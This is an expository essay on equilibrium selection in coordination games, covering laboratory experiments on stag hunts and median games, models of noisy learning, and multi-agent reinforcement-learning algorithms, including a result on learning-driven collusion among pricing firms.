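The best reply to a median of 7 is 5, the best reply to 5 is 4, and the best reply to 4 is 3. Starting from a median of 8, the best replies are 10, then 11, then 12. A difference of one in the first median can therefore cost each player 52 cents a round later.

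Five of the ten groups in the experiment had a first median below 7, and all five moved towards 3. The other five had a first median above 7, and all moved towards 12.

With seven players, one person's first choice can often decide the outcome. If each player is equally likely to start on either side of the divide, 55% of groups split four to three. In those groups, any one of the four players on the larger side could have sent everyone to the other equilibrium by starting on the opposite side. Van Huyck and his coauthors describe the low outcomes as coordination failure resulting from "small historical accidents".

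But a group's first median can persist without having caused its later choices. Al-Ubaydli points out that a group might choose the safe action in every round of a stag hunt because its members are risk-averse. Such a group would keep returning to the safe equilibrium even if somebody moved it away, so its history is not what keeps it there. This is a serious problem for interpreting the median game, where groups mostly stayed where they began.

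This is less of a problem in the continental divide game. Nobody chose 1, 2, 3 or 4 in the early rounds, so the low groups had no initial preference for 3. Their members arrived there by responding to one another. Lasting differences between people could still affect which side of the divide a group starts on.

Camerer and colleagues also model how people make their first choices. In their model, some people choose at random, others choose the best reply to random players, and others reason one or two steps further. In the continental divide game, this puts most first choices between 5 and 9, on both sides of the divide. The model therefore predicts that some groups will settle on each side, but not which ones.

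First choices also reflect the rules of the game. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Frederick Rankin in which people's first choices varied with the group's size and the statistic used. The participants apparently anticipated some of the difficulty of coordinating before any learning took place.

### How well EWA fits the choices

Camerer and Ho estimated EWA on part of the data from three sets of experiments and used it to predict the rest. They found a weight of about one half on forgone payoffs and forgetting rates between zero and about 20% a round.

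This range is too wide to show how long lock-in lasts. In Game A, a pair that forgets 20% a round soon leaves the inferior equilibrium, while a pair that forgets 5% practically never does.

Camerer and colleagues compared EWA with belief learning and reinforcement learning on several games, including the continental divide game and a median game. They fitted each model to 70% of the players and used it to predict the choices of the other 30%. The table shows how often players made the choice that each model predicted as most likely. It also shows the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to the players' actual choices, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods.

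| Model | Divide game: correct predictions | Divide game: typical probability | Median game: correct predictions | Median game: typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7% | 7% | 14% | 14% |
| EWA | 47% | 23% | 79% | 60% |
| Belief learning | 25% | 17% | 82% | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning | 45% | 17% | 74% | 52% |

EWA has five parameters and the other two models have two each, but extra parameters do not automatically improve predictions about people whose choices were not used to fit the models.

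Belief learning predicts play in the continental divide game poorly because it doesn't explain why players were more precise at the equilibrium of 12, where they earned more, than at 3. Missing either equilibrium by one costs 2 cents, so a belief learner who uses logit choice should be equally precise at both.

A weight δ below one on forgone payoffs explains this. With δ = 0.5, a player at the high equilibrium credits 12 with 112 cents and 11 with half of 110, so the difference is 57. At the low equilibrium, the player credits 3 with 60 cents and 4 with half of 58, so the difference is 31. In Game B, a lower δ also made players hold on to stag more firmly. This is the best evidence from these experiments that people respond to how much they earn as well as to how much they would gain by switching.

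Reinforcement learning has a different weakness, which is that it underestimates how quickly people change their choices. Camerer and colleagues fitted each model to six other games, then asked what players in the continental divide game would have earned if they had used it to predict their opponents. EWA would have raised their earnings by 5%, while reinforcement learning would have cut them by 9% because of this error. Crawford similarly argues that reinforcement learners adjust about ten times too slowly in the minimum and median games. The Roth–Erev model fits the minimum game much better if players in the model also learn from the most successful choice in the group.

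Estimates of δ can be distorted, however, if they treat players as identical. Camerer and Ho (1998), in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Coordination Games*, find that players in minimum and median games differ in their learning parameters, which change only slightly over time. According to the textbook chapter *Application: Experience-Weighted Attraction*, Nathaniel Wilcox noted in 2006 that pooled estimates make people look more like reinforcement learners than they are. Someone who simply likes one action keeps choosing it, which looks like a response to past rewards. The true weight on forgone payoffs may therefore be higher than one half.

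### Stag hunts with the same best replies

In a 2001 experiment, Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck tested whether the size of the incentive matters when the best replies stay the same. They used three stag hunts with the same threshold but different rewards for choosing the better reply.

We can make a similar change to Game B by setting hare's payoffs to 3.5 against stag and 1.5 against hare, and leaving stag's payoffs alone. Stag now earns 0.5 more than hare against stag and 1.5 less against hare. Both differences are half what they were, so the threshold is still 3/4. Players who make uniform mistakes would behave exactly the same way in both versions.

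Devetag and Ortmann report that larger incentives made people in the experiment converge faster and respond more strongly to their beliefs. Smaller incentives favoured the efficient equilibrium.

Logit choice can explain this result if most groups start below the threshold, because groups with small incentives respond less to the advantage of hare and drift towards it more slowly. But small incentives should also make a group less likely to stay at stag once it gets there. In noisy fictitious play with β = 5, for instance, the original Game B has a stable resting point near stag, but the half-strength version does not.

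Another possible explanation is the payoff at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which was 40, 20 or 12, depending on the game. The games with weaker incentives paid less at that equilibrium, so people who respond to the level of their earnings might have avoided it in those games.

Other stag hunt experiments give mixed results. Devetag and Ortmann discuss one in which Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton compared two sets of payoffs and found no difference when people played ten rounds with random partners. In another, by David Schmidt and colleagues, people responded to changes in risk dominance but not in payoff dominance. They still chose the payoff-dominant action more than half the time.

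### How often people deviate, and when

The experiments described so far measure noise indirectly. Two studies from 2016 instead examined which individual choices departed from a myopic best reply, meaning the best reply to what others did in the previous round.

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, studied people who played with their neighbours in a network. They found 96% of decisions were best replies. Deviations from the best reply kept occurring, but they were less common when they meant a larger loss of payoff. Some people deviated more than others, and there was little sign that deviations were clustered.

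This is evidence against uniform mistakes and in favour of something like logit choice. The two models differ greatly in Game B. If logit players at the stag equilibrium hunt hare by mistake 4% of the time, β must be about 3.2. At the hare equilibrium, where a mistake loses three times as much payoff, the same players would hunt stag only 0.007% of the time. Errors that depend on the payoff lost therefore make it even harder to reach the better equilibrium in Game B.

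Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, reach a different conclusion. They had 20 people play together for 200 rounds and showed them only a summary of the previous round. The players were split into two groups that preferred different actions, and everyone earned more when more of the others chose the same action as they did.

In the first treatment, 11 people preferred action a and 9 preferred action b. If everyone chooses a, the two groups earn 0.57 and 0.33 a round, and if everyone chooses b, they earn 0.43 and 0.67. Each group choosing its own favourite is also an equilibrium, but it is the worst one for everyone, because the groups earn only about 0.30 and 0.28. On average, the first choices were close to this split.

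More than 92% of choices were best replies. Whether players deviated depended on what the best reply would have earned them, but not on what the deviation would have earned. It also depended on their group, and deviations became less common over time. In surveys after the experiment, some players said they had deviated to show others they were unhappy with the current state.

None of the standard models fits all of this. Uniform mistakes should not depend on payoffs, and under logit choice the payoff from deviating should matter as much as the payoff from the best reply. Deliberate signals are not really mistakes, and the model of myopic players cannot explain them.

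The payoff from a best reply and the payoff from deviating are hard to separate. When one more person chooses a, the payoff from a rises and the payoff from b falls, so as long as a remains a player's best reply, a higher payoff from it always comes with a lower payoff from deviating. Only comparisons across groups, treatments or best replies can distinguish their effects. Lim and Neary's treatments offer more variation than those of Mäs and Nax, half of which had only six possible payoffs.

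If people deviate less when their best reply pays more, errors in Game B will be rarer at stag, where the best reply pays 4, than at hare, where it pays 3. This is the opposite of the logit prediction, and it matches Bergin and Lipman's suggestion that people experiment less when they are doing well. But rare errors would favour stag only if they were far rarer there than at hare.

People may not always choose the best reply to the last round. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, found that their subjects did not follow a pure best-reply rule. Their simulations matched the experiment only when they used the rule the subjects had followed, and in those simulations tightly knit networks no longer had an advantage in reaching the efficient outcome.

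How people respond to deviations is equally important, because a mistake can overturn a convention only if others respond to it. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, subjects' reactions to deviations from an established equilibrium cast doubt on the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. Experienced subjects coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, even though it was riskier. Inexperienced groups learned to coordinate by adapting, and the shape of the network did not affect how often they reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

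A newer experiment suggests that the amount of noise also depends on what other games people face. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) drew the payoffs of coordination games at random. People coordinated more often when the payoffs came from a narrower range, as they would if they used limited mental resources efficiently. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to this kind of noise. An error rate from one laboratory game may therefore be a poor guide to another, even if their payoffs are similar.

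### What a short session can show

Suppose 29 people play Game B together, all start by hunting stag, and each errs independently with the same fixed probability in every round. The group switches to hare when at least seven of them hunt hare by mistake in the same round. This happens about once in 8,500 rounds if the error rate is 4%, and about once in 150 if it is 8%.

| Error rate | Chance of leaving stag within 10 rounds | Chance of leaving stag within 200 rounds |
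|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 8% | 7% | 74% |

A ten-round session would therefore nearly always end where it started, whether people make mistakes 4% or 8% of the time. With 200 rounds, the outcome depends heavily on which error rate is right. Returning from hare to stag takes 21 simultaneous mistakes, which would happen less than once in 10^16 rounds even at the higher rate, so no experiment could observe moves in both directions often enough to measure the long-run share of time at each equilibrium.

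Running more groups is not a substitute for running each group longer. Ten groups that play 15 rounds each provide ten observations of how early choices affect later ones, but they do not show what one group would do in round 150, when its members might make fewer mistakes or respond to them differently.

Crawford goes further and says that "no amount of real data can refute a long-run prediction". Lim and Neary agree that nobody can directly test a theory about an infinite number of rounds, but argue that experiments can still test its assumptions by measuring whether people choose best replies and whether their errors fade. If errors fade, as they did in Lim and Neary's experiment, groups might never reach the long-run distribution of a model with a constant error rate.

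### How groups reach the efficient equilibrium

Devetag and Ortmann argue that the early experiments made coordination failure seem more common than it is. They conclude that it is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule", in laboratories and outside them.

Their case rests on the many design changes that help groups coordinate, such as allowing communication. In a 1992 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, two players who both chose the risky action got 1,000 points each, a player who chose it alone got nothing, and the safe action always gave 800. This is close to Game B, with a threshold of 80% instead of 75%. Players who couldn't talk often failed to coordinate on the efficient equilibrium, but the problem disappeared when both could send messages before playing.

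Keeping the same partner also helps. Clark and Sefton found that 60% of players chose the risky action in the first round of a stag hunt if they knew they would keep the same partner, compared with 30% if they expected a new one each round. The players had not yet played the game, so learning cannot explain the difference. People who expect to meet again may accept an early loss to show their partner what they intend to do.

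Roberto Weber found that a large group can coordinate if it grows slowly. A small group first establishes an efficient precedent in the minimum game, and new members see its history before they join. Other experiments raised efficiency by making the efficient equilibrium more attractive, having players play more rounds for lower stakes, or letting them adjust their choices in smaller steps.

Auctioning the right to play had one of the largest effects. In 1993, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil let 18 people bid each round for nine places in the median game. All eight groups bid the price up to a level that players could recover only at the efficient equilibrium, then reached that equilibrium within three to five rounds. None of the six groups that played without the auction had reached it. Crawford attributes about half of the improvement to an upward drift in efforts, mainly because the most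 optimistic people win the places. He attributes the other half to what players can infer from the price, since people who pay a lot to play presumably expect to coordinate well.

These results show that efficient coordination is often achievable, but not how often it happens outside the laboratory. Devetag and Ortmann acknowledge that few experimenters have tried to match their games to real situations, and that counting studies cannot settle the question. They argue that talking, observing others and meeting repeatedly are common in everyday life, so experiments that exclude them make coordination look harder than it is.

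Many of the successful changes work by altering what people expect before they have much experience of the game, so they do not rely on later mistakes to dislodge a bad convention. They are especially useful in games like the median game, where a group tends to keep its first result.

Experience with a variety of games can have a similar effect. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio had groups of eight play 75 stag hunts with changing partners. The efficient equilibrium always paid 1 and a failed attempt at it paid 0, but the payoff for the safe action changed randomly each round. The efficient action was also risk-dominant when that payoff was below one half, as in Game A, while the safe action was risk-dominant when it was above one half, as in Game B.

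In the first ten rounds, players chose the efficient action 85% of the time in games of the first kind and 65% in games of the second kind. In the last ten rounds, these figures were almost 100% and about 90%. The experimenters scrambled the labels of the actions, so players could not succeed by repeating a familiar choice. Players apparently learned to look for the equilibrium that was better for everyone, and most chose it even when it was riskier.

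## Reinforcement-learning programs in coordination games

Experimenters can only measure how often people make mistakes, but a programmer can decide how often a program makes them and whether it ever stops. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, records its rewards and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. It also explores by sometimes choosing an action at random to find out its reward. In a coordination game, these random choices also affect the rewards that the other program learns from.

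### Independent learners

When several programs learn at once, the simplest arrangement is for each to update from its own rewards and treat the others as part of its environment. Such programs are independent learners. A basic example is Q-learning for a game that never changes. The program keeps an estimate Q of what each action earns, and after each round it updates the estimate for the action it chose:

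new Q = old Q + η × (reward − old Q)

Here η is the gain. The program chooses the action with the higher estimate, except that with probability ε it explores by picking an action at random.

Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a program can treat the other players as part of its environment without error only if their behaviour is fixed. When everyone is learning, the expected reward from an action keeps changing, and the program's stored experience reflects how its partners used to behave. Proofs of convergence are therefore scarce. According to a review in Chasparis (2017), *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, the proofs for fully independent Q-learning cover only two-player games in which the players' interests are either opposed or shared.

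In Game B with η = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, each program takes the action with the lower estimated value 5% of the time. Once two programs have settled on stag, their estimates are a little under 4 for stag and 3 for hare. Each time the partner plays hare, the estimate for stag falls by a tenth, and three such rounds close together push it below 3. The program then switches to hare, and its partner usually follows. This typically happens within about a thousand rounds.

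Two programs that have settled on hare estimate the value of stag at only about 0.2, because nearly every attempt at it has failed. To raise that estimate above 3, they would have to try stag together about 13 times with hardly a failed attempt in between. When one tries stag, there is only a 5% chance that the other does too, so in practice they never switch to stag.

Constant exploration therefore has the same effect as Young's mistakes. Every action stays possible and old rewards fade, so the starting estimates stop mattering in the long run, and the programs spend nearly all their time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. How soon this happens depends on the gain, η. At η = 0.3, one slip by the partner is enough to end stag hunting, but at η = 0.01 it takes 29 in a row. Stag hunting would then outlast any realistic training run, and the starting estimates would determine the outcome.

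### When exploration fades

Programmers often reduce exploration as training goes on, so that a program uses what it has learned. How quickly they reduce it can determine which equilibrium a pair of programs keeps.

Suppose ε falls like 1/√t in the example above, with η still 0.1. Leaving stag takes three slips close together, which has a probability of roughly 1/t^(3/2) in round t. These probabilities have a finite sum, so a pair that reaches stag early may stay there for ever, even though both programs never stop exploring. If ε falls only like 1/t^(1/4), the probability of three slips falls like 1/t^(3/4), which has an infinite sum, so the pair is certain to leave stag. But leaving hare takes so many joint attempts that the probabilities of leaving hare still have a finite sum, and the programs eventually settle there permanently.

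If the noise declines slowly, it has time to move the pair to the risk-dominant equilibrium before it disappears, whereas a fast decline preserves whatever the programs learned first. Neither schedule selects stag on the basis of its higher payoff.

### An equilibrium worth 3 when one worth 4 exists

Garrido-Merchán's own example is a slightly safer stag hunt, in which a lone stag hunter gets 1 instead of 0:

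| Own action | Opponent hunts stag | Opponent hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 1 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

Stag is the better reply only if the opponent hunts it with a probability above 2/3, so hare is still risk-dominant. The players use log-linear learning, another name for the earlier rule in which two logit players revise one at a time. A player who leaves the stag equilibrium alone loses 1, and one who leaves the hare equilibrium alone loses 2, so the two equilibria have weights of e^β and e^(2β), and each mismatched pair has a weight of 1. Garrido-Merchán reports the shares of time at the two equilibria, from which the other rows follow:

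| | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 25.9% | 11.5% | 0.005% |
| Both hunt hare | 42.7% | 85.3% | 99.995% |
| Mismatch | 31.4% | 3.1% | almost never |
| Average payoff per player | 2.94 | 3.08 | 3.00 |

As the noise vanishes, the players settle on the equilibrium worth 3. Garrido-Merchán concludes that independent learners who keep exploring choose the equilibrium that best withstands a partner's mistakes, and that more data, a larger network or a better learning rate will not change this.

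The calculation does not fully support that conclusion. Log-linear players know what both actions would earn against the partner's current action, whereas independent learners see only the reward for the action they took. The Q-learners in Game B also end up at hare, but the two kinds of player can behave differently. For example, the bonus described earlier, an extra 100 whenever the partner hunts stag, has no effect on log-linear players. But with that bonus, two Q-learners at hare who happen to try stag in the same round get 104 each, which raises their estimates of stag by about 10, usually enough to make both switch at once. They also leave stag more easily, because if the partner slips even once, they lose the bonus and lower their estimate of stag.

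The remedies that Garrido-Merchán lists bias the comparison between actions. One, optimistic initialisation, starts with estimates that are too high. Another, hysteresis, learns more slowly from disappointing rewards than from good ones. In Game B, if the Q-learners use a gain of 0.1 for good surprises and 0.01 for bad ones, they leave stag after 29 slips in a row instead of three. They leave hare after about ten joint attempts instead of 13, and a failed attempt in between sets them back much less.

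This bias can lower a program's payoff when its partner is unreliable. If the partner hunts stag only half the time, stag yields 2 on average, but a program with these two gains estimates stag's value at about 3.6. It would therefore keep hunting stag even when hare yields 3.

### Learning automata

Perturbed learning automata are independent learners that skip the estimates and adjust their choice probabilities directly. In Chasparis's version, a player who chooses an action and earns a payoff updates that action's probability as follows:

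new probability = old probability + s × payoff × (1 − old probability)

The step size s is constant, and all payoffs must be positive. With a small probability λ, the player trembles and picks an action at random.

Without trembles, early play decides the outcome. Chasparis proves that the players eventually repeat one combination of actions forever, and that from any start there is a positive chance that they never change their first actions. We can calculate this chance for a stag hunt from a later Chasparis paper, which is Williams's example with 1 added to every payoff. Action A pays 5 against A and 1 against B, while action B pays 3 against A and 4 against B. If both players start with a 50% chance of choosing each action and s = 0.1, they play A together in every round with probability 8% and B together in every round with probability 5%. They can also end up repeating a mismatch forever,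 although the chance of doing so from the first round is below 0.1%.

Trembles remove the permanent mismatches. Chasparis shows that in coordination games, if trembles are rare and the step size is small, the players spend nearly all their time at Nash equilibria. Part of the proof is wrong because it treats the probability that a player adopts a new action as the probability of repeating it every time after the first try, which leaves out players who waver before adopting it. If two actions had the same payoff and one try moved a player 10% of the way towards the new one, the player would adopt it for good with probability 10%, but would do so without wavering with a probability of only about one in a million. The conclusion still holds for two-action games like these, because a player at a mismatch readily adopts a better reply, while a player at an equilibrium very rarely adopts a worse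 one.

They may not settle on the better equilibrium. Chasparis (2018), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata*, notes that the pair in the stag hunt above may end up at B, which is risk-dominant. A player who tries B at the A equilibrium still earns 3, so the new habit grows fairly quickly, whereas a player who tries A at the B equilibrium earns only 1.

The later paper's remedy is an aspiration level ρ, a running average of the player's own payoffs. The player multiplies each change in probability by a satisfaction factor:

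- If the payoff is at least ρ, the factor is 1.
- If the payoff falls short by y, the factor is 1 − y/h, but never less than h.

With h = 0.01, any noticeable shortfall cuts the change to 1% of its normal size. Players who are used to earning 5 therefore learn almost nothing from a payoff of 3 or 4, but those used to earning 4 learn at full speed if they happen to try A together and get 5.

Chasparis states that as λ and h go to zero, the players spend all their long-run time at payoff-dominant equilibria, if any exist, but he only sketches the proof. In simulations of the stag hunt with s = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, the original rule leads to B and the revised rule to A.

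The result requires that at every equilibrium, some player can make everyone worse off by switching. Game B fails this condition even after we add a constant to make its payoffs positive. It was also not covered by the earlier aspiration rule by Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma. When payoffs are noisy, automata have an advantage over such rules because they average the noise out over many small steps, while a player who compares each payoff directly with an aspiration may react to a bad measurement.

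### Bringing older rules into games with several stages

Programs often face tasks in which today's actions affect tomorrow's choices. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how to use the selection rules for one-shot games in tasks with a fixed number of stages. Their method has two parts that run side by side:

1. The critic estimates what each combination of actions is worth in each situation. This is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next situation, where the value of a situation is an average over everything the players have done there so far.
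2. The actor treats these estimates as the payoffs of a one-shot game and applies an existing learning rule to it.

The critic's averages settle as experience accumulates, so the actor eventually faces a nearly fixed game. Fictitious play also averages the whole record, and its shrinking gain causes lock-in. In the actor-critic program, the gain shrinks only for the critic. The actor keeps responding to each new round as strongly as before, so its mistakes can still overturn an equilibrium.

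The main theorem is that as mistakes become rare, the players choose only actions that are stochastically stable in the one-shot game formed by the critic's values. What this selects depends on the actor's rule:

- Log-linear learning selects the policy that maximises the potential (a single function that tracks every player's gain from switching), provided the game has one.
- The rule by Marden, Young and Pao, with its content and discontent players, selects the policy with the highest total payoff.
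- Pradelski and Young's trial-and-error learning selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, provided an equilibrium of the staged game exists.

The last two results require interdependence in every situation at every stage, so the theorem does not apply to a staged game that contains Game B at any point, just as it did not apply to Game B itself.

Zhang and colleagues test the method on a two-stage stag hunt. Two players who hunt stag in both stages each get 3.75 at the end, while hunting hare together gives them 1 each. In 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning concentrated on hare and the rule by Marden and colleagues concentrated on stag. Only the actor's rule differed, so the learning rule, not the game, determined which equilibrium was selected.

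### Testing beliefs in episodes

The algorithm in Yang and Wu (2025), *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, does cover Game B, which is its first example. Each player holds a belief about how the others play and makes a logit response to it. Everyone keeps their strategy fixed for a long block of rounds, called an epoch, and then updates:

1. With a fixed probability, a player tests whether the observed actions fit the belief.
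2. If they do not fit, the player draws a new belief at random.
3. If they do fit, the player still draws a new belief with probability ξ^f(U), where U is the payoff the player expects and f is an increasing function with positive values.

Because ξ is between 0 and 1, satisfied players explore less. With f(U) = U and ξ = 0.1, a stag hunter in Game B whose belief passes the test explores about once in 10,000 tests, and a hare hunter about once in 1,000.

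Yang and Wu prove that as ξ goes to zero, the players spend nearly all their time at approximate Nash equilibria where the worst-off player's f(U) is as high as possible. In Game B, the worst-off player gets 4 at the stag equilibrium and 3 at both the hare and mixed equilibria, so the algorithm selects stag.

In adaptive play, making mistakes rarer at higher payoffs in this way was not enough to select stag, because leaving hare took so many more mistakes than leaving stag. Here, one player's exploration can be enough to end either equilibrium. A player who draws a new belief may start acting in a way that contradicts the partner's belief, and the partner's test then fails too. Both then draw beliefs at random until they find a pair that fits, and they can reach either equilibrium. Selection therefore depends on how often players explore at each equilibrium and no longer on the depth of the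 basins. A hare hunter also notices a partner's change of action even though the hare hunter's own payoff stays at 3, so the algorithm does not need interdependent payoffs.

The theorem assumes that the logit responses are precise, the test strict and the grid of possible beliefs fine enough. It also assumes that each player always has some belief that is wrong about the others and leads to behaviour that contradicts what they believe.

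If players use different functions f, the one who is harder to satisfy gains an advantage. In Yang and Wu's second example, two players want to go out together, but one prefers opera and the other football. Each gets 2 at their favourite and 1 at the other's, and both get 0 if they separate. With f(U) = U for both, the two meeting places are equally stable. If the football fan uses U − 0.1, only football is stochastically stable, because the football fan would leave the opera slightly more often than the opera fan would leave the football. Players who could choose their own f would therefore have a reason to choose one that makes them harder to satisfy.

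### Selection and collusion

The same mechanism can help firms at their customers' expense. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends the algorithm to games that go on indefinitely, where players may see only noisy signals of one another's actions. The update changes only in the exploration probability, which is now ξ^f(V), where V is the total payoff a player expects, with future payoffs discounted. The theorem has the same form, and the selected outcomes are approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest f(V) among the players.

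In addition to the earlier assumptions, payoffs and transitions must change smoothly with strategy, every situation must be reachable from every other, and each player must have actions whose signals reveal how the others are playing. The test must also have very low error rates, which long enough epochs can ensure.

Wang and Wu apply this to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. If each produced 3, the price would rise from 4 to 6 and each would earn 18. Neither would stick to 3 in a single round, because a firm could earn 20 by producing 4 while the other produced 3. But firms that remember past output can respond to a deviation, so the repeated game also has equilibria with higher profits.

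A rule that maximises the lowest profit among the firms favours collusive equilibria. Wang and Wu show that suitable learning settings make every stochastically stable outcome collusive, although nobody programs the firms to maximise joint profit. The result holds if the firms are patient enough, remember enough and monitor each other accurately enough. Even the least profitable firm then earns more than the one-shot benchmark, and if the firms are identical, its profit can come arbitrarily close to an equal share of the monopoly profit.

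Longer memory can only raise the selected minimum or leave it unchanged, because firms that remember more can always ignore the extra information. Like the other theorems, this one describes the limit as exploration becomes rare. It does not establish how soon real pricing programs would start to collude.

### What the guarantees cost

An independent learner needs only its own rewards. Most of the algorithms that select the better equilibrium need more:

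| Algorithm | What each program observes | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Aspiration-based automata | its own payoff | positive payoffs |
| Zhang and colleagues' framework | everyone's actions | a value for every combination of actions |
| Yang and Wu's testing | everyone's actions | its own payoff table and epochs that start and end together |
| Wang and Wu's testing | the situation and a signal of the others' actions | knowledge of how actions affect payoffs, signals and later situations |

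For ten programs with two actions each, the framework needs 1,024 values per program in each situation, while an independent learner needs two. Zhang and colleagues have no results on how fast it converges, and they acknowledge that the version that learns from samples is still too inefficient for practical use.

We can apply the theorem for Yang and Wu's algorithm to Game B. If we want players to be within 0.1 of a best reply and set ξ = 0.1, the conditions require a grid of more than 20 million possible beliefs, and the stated formula gives an epoch length of more than 10^16 rounds. A computer playing a billion rounds a second would need about seven months for a single epoch, and a pair at hare would stay there for hundreds of epochs on average. These conditions are sufficient and probably far stricter than necessary, but the proof does not cover faster settings.

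The wait is even longer when players observe less. Wang and Wu allow players to observe only their own payoffs, as long as some action reveals what the others are doing. In Game B only stag does this, because hare yields 3 whatever the partner does. At the precision just described, a hare hunter tries stag about once in 10^18 rounds, and until then has no evidence of whether the partner has changed.
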